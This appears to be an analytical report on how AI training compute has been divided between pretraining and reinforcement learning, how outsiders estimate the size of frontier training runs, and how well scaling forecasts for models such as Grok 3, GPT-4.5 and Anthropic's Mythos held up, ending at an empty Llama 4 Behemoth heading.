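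The R1-Zero figures come from Khatri and colleagues, and those for Phi-4-reasoning, Llama-Nemotron Ultra and R1 come from Epoch AI. The H800 is a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, with about the same peak speed. In 100,000 hours at full 16-bit peak, it could perform at most 3.6e23 operations, so the two DeepSeek rows can't describe the same amount of work. R1 and R1-Zero are different models, which may explain part of the gap, but outside estimates of RL compute are clearly rough even for a fairly open developer.

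Llama-Nemotron Ultra scored about as well as R1 and o1 on benchmarks, but its developer had first trained it on reasoning written by R1. Phi-4-reasoning likewise learned from reasoning written by an OpenAI model. A good score on a reasoning benchmark is therefore weak evidence of how much reinforcement learning a developer did.

### Ord's argument that RL scales poorly

In late 2025, Ord argued that RL adds little ability per unit of compute, and that most of its benefit comes from teaching models to use longer answers. He compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet with its likely base model and found that the reasoning model was only somewhat better at equal answer length. Most of the improvement came from answers about 30 times as long, and the customer or the developer has to pay for that extra length each time the model is used.

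His estimate for further RL comes from the o1 charts. The RL line is about half as steep as the inference line, so using ten times the RL compute raises the score about as much as making answers three times as long, and using 10,000 times the RL compute raises it about as much as making them 100 times as long. As a check, he compared o1 with o3, which needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score. He found a similar gap between o3 and GPT-5, but this check is weaker because he assumed that GPT-5 had ten times o3's RL compute.

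Ord then estimates how much RL compute would match a given increase in pretraining compute. He cites two estimates that 100 times the training compute is worth about 1,000 times the inference compute. On a logarithmic scale, performance rises half as fast with RL compute as with inference compute, so matching 1,000 times the inference compute takes 1,000,000 times the RL compute. Each model from GPT-2 to GPT-4 used roughly 100 times the pretraining compute of its predecessor, so by this estimate another such step through RL alone would need a millionfold increase in RL compute.

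Early increases in RL still added little to total training compute, because RL started so small. If RL uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase in RL raises the total from 1.01 to 1.1 times the compute used for pretraining. Once RL uses as much compute as pretraining, the next tenfold increase raises the total from 2 to 11 times that amount, which is a 5.5-fold increase. Ord concluded that the industry was near the end of RL scaling that adds so little to the total, with perhaps a further factor of 10 or 100 to come.

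Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts that RL makes new tasks possible largely through longer outputs, but disputes the numbers. It argues that slopes estimated from a few dots on unlabelled charts are unreliable, and that OpenAI had little reason to make RL efficient while it cost little. In experiments by Khatri and colleagues, the best method had more than twice the slope of a common older one, though at much smaller scales than o1.

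Epoch AI also argues that long answers don't stay expensive. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. In December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million tokens for the same score, at about a third of the cost. Epoch AI estimates that the cost of a given ability falls by a factor of very roughly five to ten each year, but warns that benchmarks may overstate the ability of the small, cheap models that make this possible. Falling costs help customers who want last year's ability for less, but are less help to a developer who wants the newest ability now, which is the case that matters for forecasting the next model.

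One of the best objections to Ord's essay came from a commenter on its forum version, *How well does RL scale?* The commenter argued that RL raises the performance level at which longer reasoning stops helping, so no amount of inference would make the base model equal to the trained one. Ord agreed that RL unlocks longer reasoning, and said his point was that developers must pay for both.

Another commenter pointed out that if RL were 10,000 times less efficient than pretraining at every stage, its curve would shift sideways on a logarithmic axis and keep the same slope. Any slope shallower than that means RL becomes less efficient as training goes on. The commenter proposed longer answers as one cause, and Ord agreed that they contributed. He noted that in DeepSeek's training of R1, answers grew about linearly, from 500 tokens to around 9,000. If the compute used per step grows linearly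 too, total compute grows as the square of the number of steps, so 100 times the compute allows only ten times as many steps. A score that rises with the logarithm of the number of steps then rises half as fast with the logarithm of compute.

If that explanation is right, the poor slope is partly an engineering problem, since developers can train models to be brief. The second commenter guessed that to match a given increase in pretraining, RL compute would have to grow by that increase raised to the power of 1.5 to 2, instead of Ord's 3. Matching a 100-fold increase would then take 1,000 to 10,000 times the RL compute, instead of 1,000,000. The half slope seems a fair reading of o1's results on AIME, but the millionfold figure deserves little weight because it depends on several uncertain conversions multiplied together.

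### Why RL compute could not keep growing so fast

OpenAI released o3 four months after o1, with ten times the RL compute. Total training compute at the frontier was growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI argued that RL compute could grow faster than the total only while it was a small part of the total. If RL compute grows tenfold every four months, the gap between it and total frontier compute shrinks by about 2.4 orders of magnitude a year, so an RL budget 100 times smaller than the total would match it in about ten months. After that, RL compute can grow only as fast as the total.

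A shortage of suitable problems could slow the growth of post-training sooner. Progress could also continue after compute growth slows, if better data and methods account for most of the gains so far. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's researchers expected the growth of post-training to last not much more than a year, and its end to make large pretraining runs attractive again.

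Grok 4 fits the first half of the argument, because xAI claimed that its RL compute had reached pretraining scale within a year of o1's announcement. It is unclear whether growth in RL compute then slowed in 2026, because the leading developers seldom disclose how much they use. Rising benchmark scores aren't enough to tell, since better methods, larger base models and longer answers also raise them.

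### One budget, three uses

A hypothetical example can show why the best use of compute changes. A developer has 100 extra units of compute to spend on a larger base model, more RL or longer answers. Ord's conversions measure each gain by how many times longer the old model's answers would have to be to match it. Multiplying inference compute by m gives a gain of m, while the same increase gives m^0.5 for RL and m^1.5 for pretraining.

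A larger model also takes more compute to run, both during RL and when serving customers. If model size grows as the square root of pretraining compute, as the Chinchilla results suggest, part of the 100 units has to go to this extra compute.

| Present spending: pretraining / RL / answers | Larger base model | More RL | Longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 10 / 100 | 2.2 | 3.3 | 2.0 |
| 100 / 100 / 100 | 1.9 | 1.4 | 2.0 |
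| 100 / 100 / 1,000 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.1 |

In the first row, adding 100 units to RL increases its compute elevenfold, which beats the alternatives even at Ord's poor rate. In the second, the same addition only doubles RL compute, and longer answers work best, slightly ahead of a larger model. The third developer has ten times as many users, so lengthening every answer takes much more compute, and RL is again the best choice.

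If better methods doubled the slope of RL, its gains would be 11, 2 and 2, and it would be at least as good as the alternatives in every row. The ranking therefore depends on a slope that outsiders know only from a few charts. It also depends on the developer having enough good problems to keep the model below its ceiling.

### What a cluster's size no longer reveals

If a developer with 100,000 H100s devotes half of a 100-day, 16-bit run to RL, pretraining gets eight times GPT-4's compute instead of 16 times. Under the refitted Chinchilla constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, reducible loss then falls by 31% instead of 39%. An outsider who assumed the whole run was pretraining would be only moderately wrong about the loss, but could be far off on a benchmark like AIME, where RL and longer reasoning have raised scores by tens of points.

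The developer may also use the chips for something other than the new model. Transformer cites an estimate that 44% of OpenAI's compute went to inference, and reports that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than its predecessor. RL also depends less on a single site. The chips that generate attempts don't have to exchange corrections at every step, so a developer could spread that work over data centres too far apart for ordinary pretraining.

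Anyone forecasting capability from cluster size now needs to state how compute will be split between pretraining and RL, and how long they assume the model's answers on the benchmark will be. Otherwise, they can explain almost any score afterwards by choosing a convenient split.

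## How large the largest training runs have been, and how well that was forecast

Forecasting from the size of a cluster requires an estimate of the compute used to train one model. Published figures usually describe something larger, either the capacity of a site or all the chips a company uses. By 2026, both had grown far beyond any training run that outsiders could document.

### Sites, companies and training runs

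Since Colossus started up in August 2024, the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*. That is about 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI credits the campus that Amazon built for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana, with roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents and 1.1 gigawatts of power. (Colossus 2 has more computing power on less electricity, so a ranking of sites by gigawatts can differ from one by H100-equivalents.)

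A company's total covers many sites, and OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and inference together:

| Developer | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
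| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

OpenAI's row is the best supported among the companies that rent their chips, because OpenAI has disclosed its power use, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts these figures into 103,000, 386,000 and 1.74 million H100-equivalents, a 17-fold rise in two years, by assuming that each year's additions matched the mix of chips Nvidia was selling. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bills gives a similar figure for 2025, 1.64 million, but its figure for 2024, 506,000, is about a third higher than the estimate from power use.

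The Anthropic figure is less certain. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) takes it mainly from a memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. A rival's estimate may be biased, and this one is hard to reconcile with reports that Anthropic spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing in 2025. Epoch AI checks the figure against the Indiana campus, which had about 470,000 H100-equivalents at the end of that year. Since Anthropic also rents Nvidia and Google chips, a total above a million is plausible. A training run filling the Indiana campus, Anthropic's best-known site, would then have used about 40% of the company's compute.

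Very little of a company's compute goes into final training runs, which produce the models it releases. OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between inference and research and development (R&D). Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, put the final runs' share of OpenAI's R&D compute spending in 2024 at 9.6%. They calculated shares of 22.6% for MiniMax and 12.3% for Z.ai, two Chinese developers that published their spending when they listed on the stock exchange. The rest of the R&D compute spending went to experiments, synthetic data and models that the companies never released. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic quoted in Transformer, says that a developer wants to be sure it has the algorithms right before it commits to a long pretraining run.

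These shares are rough. About 40% of MiniMax's training spending in the calculation went on a single video model, which Denain and Wu estimated cost between $5 million and $51 million. Without its video models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12%. Their article also gives two ranges for utilisation during RL, 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. The shares are of spending, and experiments probably keep chips less busy than final runs do, so the final runs' share of the FLOP is likely to be higher.

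Even rough estimates of how a company divides its compute show that one model uses far less than the total. If OpenAI had put its entire end-of-2025 fleet into a single 100-day run, with 8-bit numbers and 35% utilisation, the run would have used about 1e28 FLOP. If its compute grew at a steady rate during 2025, half went to R&D, and final runs took a tenth of that half, as in 2024, all the year's final runs together would have used about 6e26 FLOP at 16 bits or 1e27 at 8 bits. OpenAI released several models in 2025, and each would have had only part of that.

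### How outsiders estimate a run

The most direct way to estimate a training run's compute is to multiply hardware by time, as in the formula for a cluster's output. Epoch AI's figures for GPT-4 (2.1e25 FLOP) and Grok 3 (4.6e26) come from this method. It works well for xAI because the company and its owner, Elon Musk, have talked publicly about their chips and training times. When a developer reveals only what a run cost, an estimator can calculate the chip-hours from the price. For example, $30 million at $2 an hour buys 15 million H100-hours, or about 2.1e25 FLOP at 16 bits and 40% utilisation. Anthropic said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost a few tens of millions of dollars, from which Epoch AI estimated between 1.1e25 and 1.0e26 FLOP, a ninefold range that is about as narrow as such a vague figure allows.

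If a developer publishes a model's parameter count (N) and the number of tokens it was trained on (D), training compute can be estimated as C = 6ND, without any information about the hardware. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8e25 FLOP. This is usually the most accurate method, but it leaves out RL, and the leading closed developers publish neither number.

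For many closed models the remaining option is imputation, which means working backwards from benchmark scores. Epoch AI used it in a search for models trained with more than 1e25 FLOP, a threshold in European law. The procedure was:

1. Collect benchmark scores for models whose training compute is known.
2. Keep only the models that get at least as much performance from their compute as the Llama 3 family, since the secret models are probably efficient too.
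3. For each benchmark, fit an S-shaped curve of score against compute.
4. Find the compute at which each curve reaches the secret model's score, and take the median over the benchmarks.

Epoch AI tested this method by hiding the known compute of one model at a time and estimating it. The average error was a factor of 2.2, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.0. The method gave 2.6e25 FLOP for Llama 3 405B, compared with an actual 3.8e25, and 4.6e24 for DeepSeek-V2, compared with an actual 1.0e24. Epoch AI did not apply it to reasoning models such as o1, because their scores depend heavily on inference compute, or to Gemini 2.0 Pro, because better training methods by the time of its release would have made its compute look too high.

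Epoch AI calls imputed figures fairly speculative. For deciding whether a model probably crossed a legal threshold, they are reasonable.

### Why imputed figures cannot test whether compute predicts ability

Imputation assumes that compute predicts scores. Anyone who then plots scores against the imputed compute will find that compute predicts scores.

Suppose the curve for some benchmark passes through a score of 70% at 6e25 FLOP. One secretive developer reaches 70% with 3e25 FLOP because it has unusually good data. Another uses 2e26 FLOP and also gets 70%, because something went wrong. An estimator who knows only the scores assigns 6e25 FLOP to both, which puts both models exactly on the curve. The data then no longer show that one developer was efficient and the other had a disappointing run. Adding fifty more models with compute estimated this way would make the correlation look very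 strong without adding any evidence.

This happened with DeepSeek-V2. The model scored well for the amount of compute used to train it, so the method overestimated that amount.

GPT-4.5 may be an example of the opposite error. Epoch AI's benchmark-based estimate is 6.4e25 FLOP, three times GPT-4's compute. But Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* describes the model as one more tenfold step in pretraining, which would be about 2e26. Vladimir Nesov, who publishes detailed estimates of AI compute on the forum LessWrong, thinks it was probably around 6e26, about what 100,000 H100s supply at 8-bit precision. Epoch AI's own note on Claude Opus 4 groups GPT-4.5 with Grok 3 as a "next-generation" model, even though its compute figure for GPT-4.5 is a seventh of the one for Grok 3. The highest estimate is about ten times the lowest, a gap as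 large as the step in cluster size whose effect a forecaster wants to measure. GPT-4.5 was an ordinary model for its compute if the lowest estimate is right, but fell far short of what the curve would predict if the highest is.

Circularity can also arise indirectly, when the compute estimate for one model relies on another model. Epoch AI's figures for Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 start from the assumption that they were scaled up from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, whose compute Epoch AI had imputed. Epoch AI listed GPT-4.1 as above 1e25 FLOP partly because it outperformed GPT-4.5. A researcher therefore has to check the method behind each figure before using it to test a compute-based forecast.

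Only nine of the 33 listed models have compute figures that Epoch AI marks as high-precision, and of those only Grok 3 is above 1e26 FLOP. Every figure for an OpenAI model after GPT-4 is estimated from benchmark scores. Excluding such estimates avoids the circularity of predicting benchmark scores from compute figures that were derived from them, but it leaves a small and possibly unusual sample. A commenter on *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* argues that Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 are widely believed to have been trained with a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. If so, the best-documented large runs gained less capability per FLOP than the undisclosed ones.

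### The largest known run and the undisclosed ones

A September 2026 copy of Epoch AI's summary lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5e26 FLOP. The most literal reading of xAI's launch chart is that Grok 4 had the same pretraining compute as Grok 3 and used as many FLOP in RL as in pretraining, which would total about 9e26. So either the pretraining run was smaller or, more likely, the "pretraining scale" RL used far fewer FLOP than the pretraining did.

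"Largest known" also leaves room for larger runs that nobody has disclosed. The leading candidate is Anthropic's Mythos 5, released in June 2026. Nesov had estimated about 1.3e27 FLOP for it, by this chain of assumptions:

- A leading developer had 1 to 2 gigawatts of its own computing capacity at the end of 2025.
- It gave about 300 megawatts of that to pretraining, enough for 200,000 H100s or 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium 2 chips.
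- The run lasted three months at 40% utilisation.
- The model trained with 8-bit numbers. Nesov bases this on Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which is 4.4 times as fast at 8 bits as at 16, where the ratio used to be two.

Multiplying 200,000 × 2e15 × 0.4 × 7.9e6 seconds gives about 1.3e27. The first assumption agrees with Epoch AI's estimates of company totals, but the others are guesses about how Anthropic used its chips. If the training used only 16-bit numbers, the result would be half as large.

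Ryan Greenblatt, another AI researcher, speculated that Mythos used around 1e27 FLOP. Like Nesov, he based his estimate on Anthropic's total compute, so their agreement adds little evidence. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of Mythos Preview that quotes Greenblatt, found no reliable compute estimates for recent models.

In December 2026 Anthropic said that most of the Claude models it had released that year used less than 1e26 FLOP, and many used far less, according to *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* on the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, added in a post that some of these models had pushed the frontier of capability and that outsiders generally overestimated Anthropic's training compute (IT之家, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). He also clarified that the figure includes RL and other post-training, according to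 *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026).

That ceiling is less than five times GPT-4's compute and only a fifth of Grok 4's. A cluster of 100,000 H100s could reach it in about 29 days at 16-bit precision, and all the chips Anthropic was using at the end of 2025 could reach it in two and a half days.

Nobody outside Anthropic has audited the statement, and McCandlish made it while arguing for a policy. He wants regulators to lower their compute threshold from 1e26 to 1e25 FLOP, because the higher one excludes capable models. But the lower threshold would bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation, and he acknowledged that publishing the figure hurt the company competitively. Anthropic also believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so its numbers may not apply to them.

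The statement covers only "most" models, so Mythos and the related Fable models, and probably Opus 5.5, could still have used more than 1e26 FLOP, as Nesov points out in a comment on backslashN's post. He infers that some Opus models, probably versions 4.5 to 4.8, did fall below that threshold. He had estimated that an Opus 4 model began with 3e26 FLOP at 8 bits, on the equivalent of 50,000 H100s. He now thinks 25,000 H100s at 16 bits is more likely, or a little under 8e25 FLOP for a three-month run. If he has identified the right models, a careful outsider's estimate was about four times too high.

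Nesov then considers a case in which Fable 5.0 used 3e26 FLOP at 16 bits, which would be less than Grok 4 used. He has cut his estimate for Anthropic's next, larger pretraining run from 6e27 FLOP at 8 bits to 1.5e27 at 16 bits. The plausible range for the largest Claude run of 2026 is therefore a few times 1e26 to somewhat over 1e27 FLOP, and Grok 4 may or may not still hold the record.

Some of this uncertainty is about which training to count toward a model's total compute. Nesov suspects that both OpenAI and Anthropic keep pretraining their existing base models between releases, and that some Opus versions may have learned from a larger model's outputs. A developer could count only the latest stage of training, all training since the start of the base model, or the larger model's training as well. These totals could differ severalfold for the same model.

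### Is the growth of five times a year still holding?

Epoch AI estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from fourfold to sixfold. GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Three and a half years of growth from its 2.15e25 FLOP would give these figures for September 2026:

| Growth per year | Compute in September 2026 | Multiple of Grok 4's 5e26 |
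|---|---|---|
| 4 times | 2.8e27 FLOP | 5.5 |
| 5 times | 6.0e27 FLOP | 12 |
| 6 times | 1.1e28 FLOP | 23 |

The largest known run is therefore below even the slow end of the range. Grok 3, from February 2025, was almost exactly on the fivefold line. Grok 4, five months later, used a little over half the compute the line implied, and no documented run exceeded Grok 4 in the next 14 months. The record grew 3.9-fold a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4. If Grok 4 still held the record in September 2026, the rate since GPT-4 had dropped to about 2.5-fold a year.

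If Nesov's original estimate of 1.3e27 FLOP for Mythos 5 is right, the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 3.5-fold a year from GPT-4 to June 2026. That would be a much milder slowdown, but the growth rate would still be below Epoch AI's interval.

Extrapolating from GPT-4 may overstate the trend, because Epoch AI fits its growth rate to many models since 2020 and GPT-4 could have been above the fitted line when it appeared. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* finds that Epoch AI's longer trend would predict roughly 1e27 FLOP for Mythos Preview in early 2026, whereas fivefold annual growth from GPT-4 gives about 3e27 for April of that year. The choice of starting point therefore changes the prediction by a factor of about three, but the gap between 6e27 and 5e26 is too large for that choice alone to explain.

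A shortage of chips doesn't explain it either. All of Colossus 2 could supply about 6.7e27 FLOP in 100 days, a little more than the fivefold line implies, and the biggest companies had more chips in total than Colossus 2. Either a developer has carried out a very large run in secret, or the developers chose to use their chips for other things. Anthropic's statement supports the second explanation, at least for Anthropic. There is too little public evidence to say which explanation applies to OpenAI and Google.

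### Forecasts of run size

Epoch AI's 2024 study of whether scaling could continue through 2030 concluded that a training run of 2e29 FLOP would probably be feasible by the end of the decade. It is too early to check this forecast, and because it concerns what developers could do if they chose to pay for it, a smaller run in 2030 would not alone refute it. Physical capacity seems to be growing well so far, with record sites growing 3.3-fold a year and OpenAI's total compute about fourfold. Training runs are behind. A forecaster who read the study as a prediction of actual runs would have expected one of 2.8e27 FLOP by September 2026, at fourfold growth a year, and no documented run comes near that. From 5e26 FLOP in September 2026, the record would have to grow about fourfold every year to reach 2e29 by the end of 2030.

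The public record so far supports *Scaling of AI training runs will slow down after GPT-5* (2024), a forum post. GPT-5 came out in August 2025, a month after Grok 4, and no known run has been larger since. This support is provisional, because the disclosure of one run of several times 1e27 would overturn it. The slowdown in known runs looks more like a decision about how to use compute than a result of developers failing to find sites and power, because sites kept growing, doubling every seven months. Developers could reverse that decision with a single large run.

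Nesov predicted that no GPT-5 trained with 2e27 FLOP would appear in 2025. He was almost certainly right, although OpenAI has not published the model's compute. At 8-bit precision and 35% utilisation, a 100-day run of that size would need about 330,000 H100s, most of the 386,000 H100 equivalents that OpenAI had for all its work at the end of 2024. At 16-bit precision, it would need about 585,000, even with utilisation at 40%. GPT-5 also reportedly used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. This is the only one of these forecasts that can be scored as resolved, and it succeeded because it was about an upper limit. A company's total capacity can rule out a run that is too big, but it is little help in predicting how far below the limit the next model will be.

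A forecast that no pretraining run would reach 1e27 FLOP before 2027 is much harder to score. As of December 2026 the deadline has not passed, and the best guesses fall on both sides of the threshold. Nesov's original figure for Mythos 5 is above it, Greenblatt's is right at it, and the 3e26 in Nesov's December comment is well below it. The forecast covers only pretraining, so a published compute total would not settle a close case unless the developer also said how much of it was RL. Numerical precision matters too, because the same chips running for the same time could exceed 1e27 FLOP at 8 bits but fall short at 16.

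The timing of large runs now also depends partly on policy. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Anthropic moved the start of its next pretraining run from November 2026 to January 2027 to improve its security and alignment work. The article is sceptical of Anthropic's motives and notes that nobody outside the company saw the original date or will be able to see when the run begins. A large run that started in November would probably not have finished by the new year, so the delay matters only if the forecast counts runs by their start date.

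## Models trained at the 100,000-GPU scale

In February 2025, xAI released Grok 3, and ten days later OpenAI released GPT-4.5. Both models came from much larger training runs than GPT-4's. Meta was working on a third very large model, Llama 4 Behemoth. These three models are the closest thing to a direct test of what people expected from bigger clusters, although each developer also changed its data and methods, which makes the effect of the hardware hard to isolate.

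### Grok 3

Grok 3 is the simplest case, because xAI trained it on a known cluster and gave its compute relative to that of its predecessor, Grok 2. xAI trained Grok 2 on about 15,000 H100s, according to Fortune (2024). In July 2024, Musk said he hoped to release Grok 3 by December and that it should be the most powerful AI in the world at that point.

Musk later announced that pretraining had taken "10X more compute than Grok 2". Shilov, in *Elon Musk confirms that Grok 3 is coming soon*, inferred from the timing that xAI had used Colossus's roughly 100,000 H100s. At the launch, xAI's researchers put the increase at 10 to 15 times, according to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk's xAI unveils Grok-3 with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2025). xAI's written announcement, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), claims ten times the compute of "previous state-of-the-art models". That is a different and bolder claim,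 because xAI's rivals kept their compute secret.

The number of chips rose only 6.7-fold, so the rest of the increase must have come from a longer run, higher utilisation or lower precision. R&D World gives a reported figure of 200 million GPU-hours, which is 83 days on 100,000 GPUs. That would supply about 2.9e26 FLOP at 16 bits and 40% utilisation, or 5.0e26 at 8 bits and 35%. Epoch AI's estimate of 4.6e26 lies between the two. (*Grok 3 Scales Up* gives the hardware as 200,000 H100s, but xAI said at the launch that it was still preparing to train larger models on its 200,000-GPU cluster.)

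With reasoning turned off, xAI reported these scores:

| Benchmark | Grok 3 | Grok 3 mini | Best rival in xAI's comparison | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (science) | 75.4% | 66.2% | 65.0% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 53.6% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 52.2% | 39.7% | 39.2% (DeepSeek-V3) | 9.3% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 57.0% | 41.5% | 40.2% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 32.3% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 79.9% | 78.9% | 79.1% (Gemini 2.0) | 72.6% |
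| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 43.6% | 21.7% | 44.3% (Gemini 2.0) | 38.2% |

Grok 3 led its rivals by more than ten points on the first three tests and was about level with Gemini on the other two. Pretraining compute is one possible explanation for the leads. Another is reinforcement learning, which xAI had used to train the Grok 3 family mainly on mathematics and programming, two of the three areas where it was furthest ahead. The leads may also reflect xAI's choice of benchmarks.

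Comparing Grok 3 with DeepSeek-V3 gives a rough idea of how much the extra compute improved its scores. DeepSeek trained V3 in about 2.8 million GPU-hours, a seventieth of Grok 3's reported total, on chips of about the same speed. Grok 3 scored 16 points higher on GPQA and four points higher on MMLU-Pro. Epoch AI finds that GPQA scores across many models rise by around 12 points for each tenfold increase in training compute, so a seventyfold increase should add about 22 points. Grok 3's lead was somewhat smaller, which suggests that DeepSeek used its GPU-hours more efficiently.

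Reasoning almost removed the gap between xAI's two models. When both could reason at length, Grok 3 scored 85% on GPQA and Grok 3 mini scored 84%, while on LiveCodeBench the smaller model led by 80.4% to 79.4%. The larger model kept an advantage in factual knowledge, scoring twice as high on SimpleQA, since a model can't work out an obscure date by reasoning for longer. xAI recommended the smaller model for technical problems that don't need much knowledge of the world.

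Musk's forecast was fairly accurate. An early version of Grok 3 topped Chatbot Arena, a site where users vote between anonymous answers. After trying the model for about two hours, OpenAI co-founder Andrej Karpathy placed its reasoning mode around the level of o1-pro, OpenAI's best at the time, and slightly above DeepSeek-R1 (quoted in Willison, 2025). Grok 3 was about two months late and its lead was narrow, but a forecaster who knew only that xAI was building a cluster of 100,000 H100s would have been right to expect the best model or one close to it.

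### GPT-4.5 and the version-number rule

OpenAI's version numbers used to indicate training compute. In a company video about training GPT-4.5, transcribed in Lockwood's *GPT 4.5*, OpenAI's staff explain that each whole number stands for a 100-fold increase. Half a version is half of that on a logarithmic scale, so GPT-4.5 should have used about ten times as much compute as GPT-4. Karpathy, who had early access, also said it used ten times the pretraining compute. According to The Decoder's *GPT 4.5 is "proof that we can continue the scaling paradigm"*, OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, placed the model at "that next order of magnitude" and said that its results matched projections from the company's earlier models.

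The rule is loose. Chen spoke of an order of magnitude from computing power and efficiency gains, so some of the tenfold increase may come from better methods. Epoch AI suspects that GPT-4.5 was also an attempt to build GPT-5. If so, OpenAI may have chosen the version number after it saw the results, which would make the name poor evidence of how much compute went in. Outside guesses about the model's size don't settle the amount. According to Fortune (2025), experts thought it might have 4 to 5 trillion parameters, against 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. If the training text grew in the same proportion, compute would have risen five- to eightfold. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* assumes five times the parameters and twice the text, which gives a tenfold increase.

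OpenAI had no single cluster large enough for the run. Amin Tootoonchian, its chief system architect, says in the video that the company had to spread training over several clusters and change how it managed the state of the run. The team could barely keep the software running, and the estimated time to completion was around two years until engineers fixed enough problems to reduce it. OpenAI's staff also say that they had mostly been short of compute up to GPT-4, but became short of some kinds of data with GPT-4.5.

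OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.5* (2025) calls the model the company's largest and best for chat, and claims that every new order of magnitude of compute brings novel capabilities. It compares GPT-4.5, which answers without a separate reasoning stage, with GPT-4o and with o3-mini, a small reasoning model:

| Benchmark | GPT-4.5 | GPT-4o | o3-mini (high effort) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (short factual questions) | 62.5% | 38.2% | 15% |
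| GPQA (science) | 71.4% | 53.6% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 36.7% | 9.3% | 87.3% |
| MMMLU (knowledge in many languages) | 85.1% | 81.5% | 81.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 38.0% | 30.7% | 61.0% |
| SWE-Lancer Diamond (freelance programming jobs) | 32.6% | 23.3% | 10.8% |

GPT-4.5 beat GPT-4o on every test in the table, and by 24 points on factual questions, which confirmed the expectation that a larger model would know more. But a much smaller model with reasoning training easily beat GPT-4.5 at mathematics, science and one of the two programming tests.

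Smaller rivals without reasoning also beat GPT-4.5 at programming. On a coding benchmark from the developer of the programming tool Aider, GPT-4.5 scored 45%, about twice GPT-4o's 23.1%, but DeepSeek-V3 scored 48% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 60%, or 65% with reasoning (Willison, 2025, *Initial impressions of GPT-4.5*). Anthropic told Interconnects that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was not a 1e26-FLOP model. The Decoder suggests that GPT-4.5's training data was part of the reason for its weaker results, because its knowledge cutoff was October 2023 and developers had since become much better at producing synthetic data. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer he believes OpenAI thought GPT-4.5 was worse at coding than a Claude model older than 3.7 Sonnet, and saw this as a disaster.

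Karpathy judged GPT-4.5 more favorably. He recalled a hackathon two years earlier where people had struggled to find prompts that clearly showed GPT-4 was better than GPT-3.5, and felt he was in the same position again. "Everything is a little bit better," he wrote, but in ways that were hard to point to. According to Fast Company Middle East, he saw the improvement as a measure of the ability that comes "for free" from pretraining a bigger model. Ordinary users also found the difference hard to see. OpenAI's testers preferred GPT-4.5 to GPT-4o between 57% and 63% of the time, depending on the kind of question, while GPT-4o won four of five rounds in Karpathy's own online polls.

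Interconnects had expected the effects of this round of scaling to be obvious, and admitted that they weren't. Some of the disappointment came from the choice of comparison. GPT-4 had looked like a leap over GPT-3.5, but by 2025 people were comparing GPT-4.5 with models that had improved on GPT-4 over two years. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it's just resting*, the blogger tmychow tried to correct for this by using Meta's Llama 3 family. Its eight text models, which range from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, were released within eight months of each other, so their training methods probably differed little. tmychow fitted a line to their benchmark scores as a function of compute and extended it to ten times GPT-4's compute. GPT-4.5's scores were on or above that line.

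This is a good argument that GPT-4.5 was not a failure of scaling, but it depends on the model having used ten times GPT-4's compute, and outside estimates range from three to nearly thirty times. A commenter on the essay pointed out that post-training had become more effective and perhaps more focused on the benchmarks, so someone comparing generations can attribute gains from post-training to pretraining.

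OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 from its API, the service through which other companies' software uses its models, because of the model's price. It charged developers $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens, 30 and 15 times as much as for GPT-4o. It warned at launch that it might not keep GPT-4.5 in the API, and it announced the withdrawal about six weeks later. The first version of the model's safety report also contained the sentence "GPT-4.5 is not a frontier model", which OpenAI later removed. A forecast could therefore have been roughly right about GPT-4.5's capability but useless for predicting which OpenAI model people would be using a year later.

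### Llama 4 Behemoth

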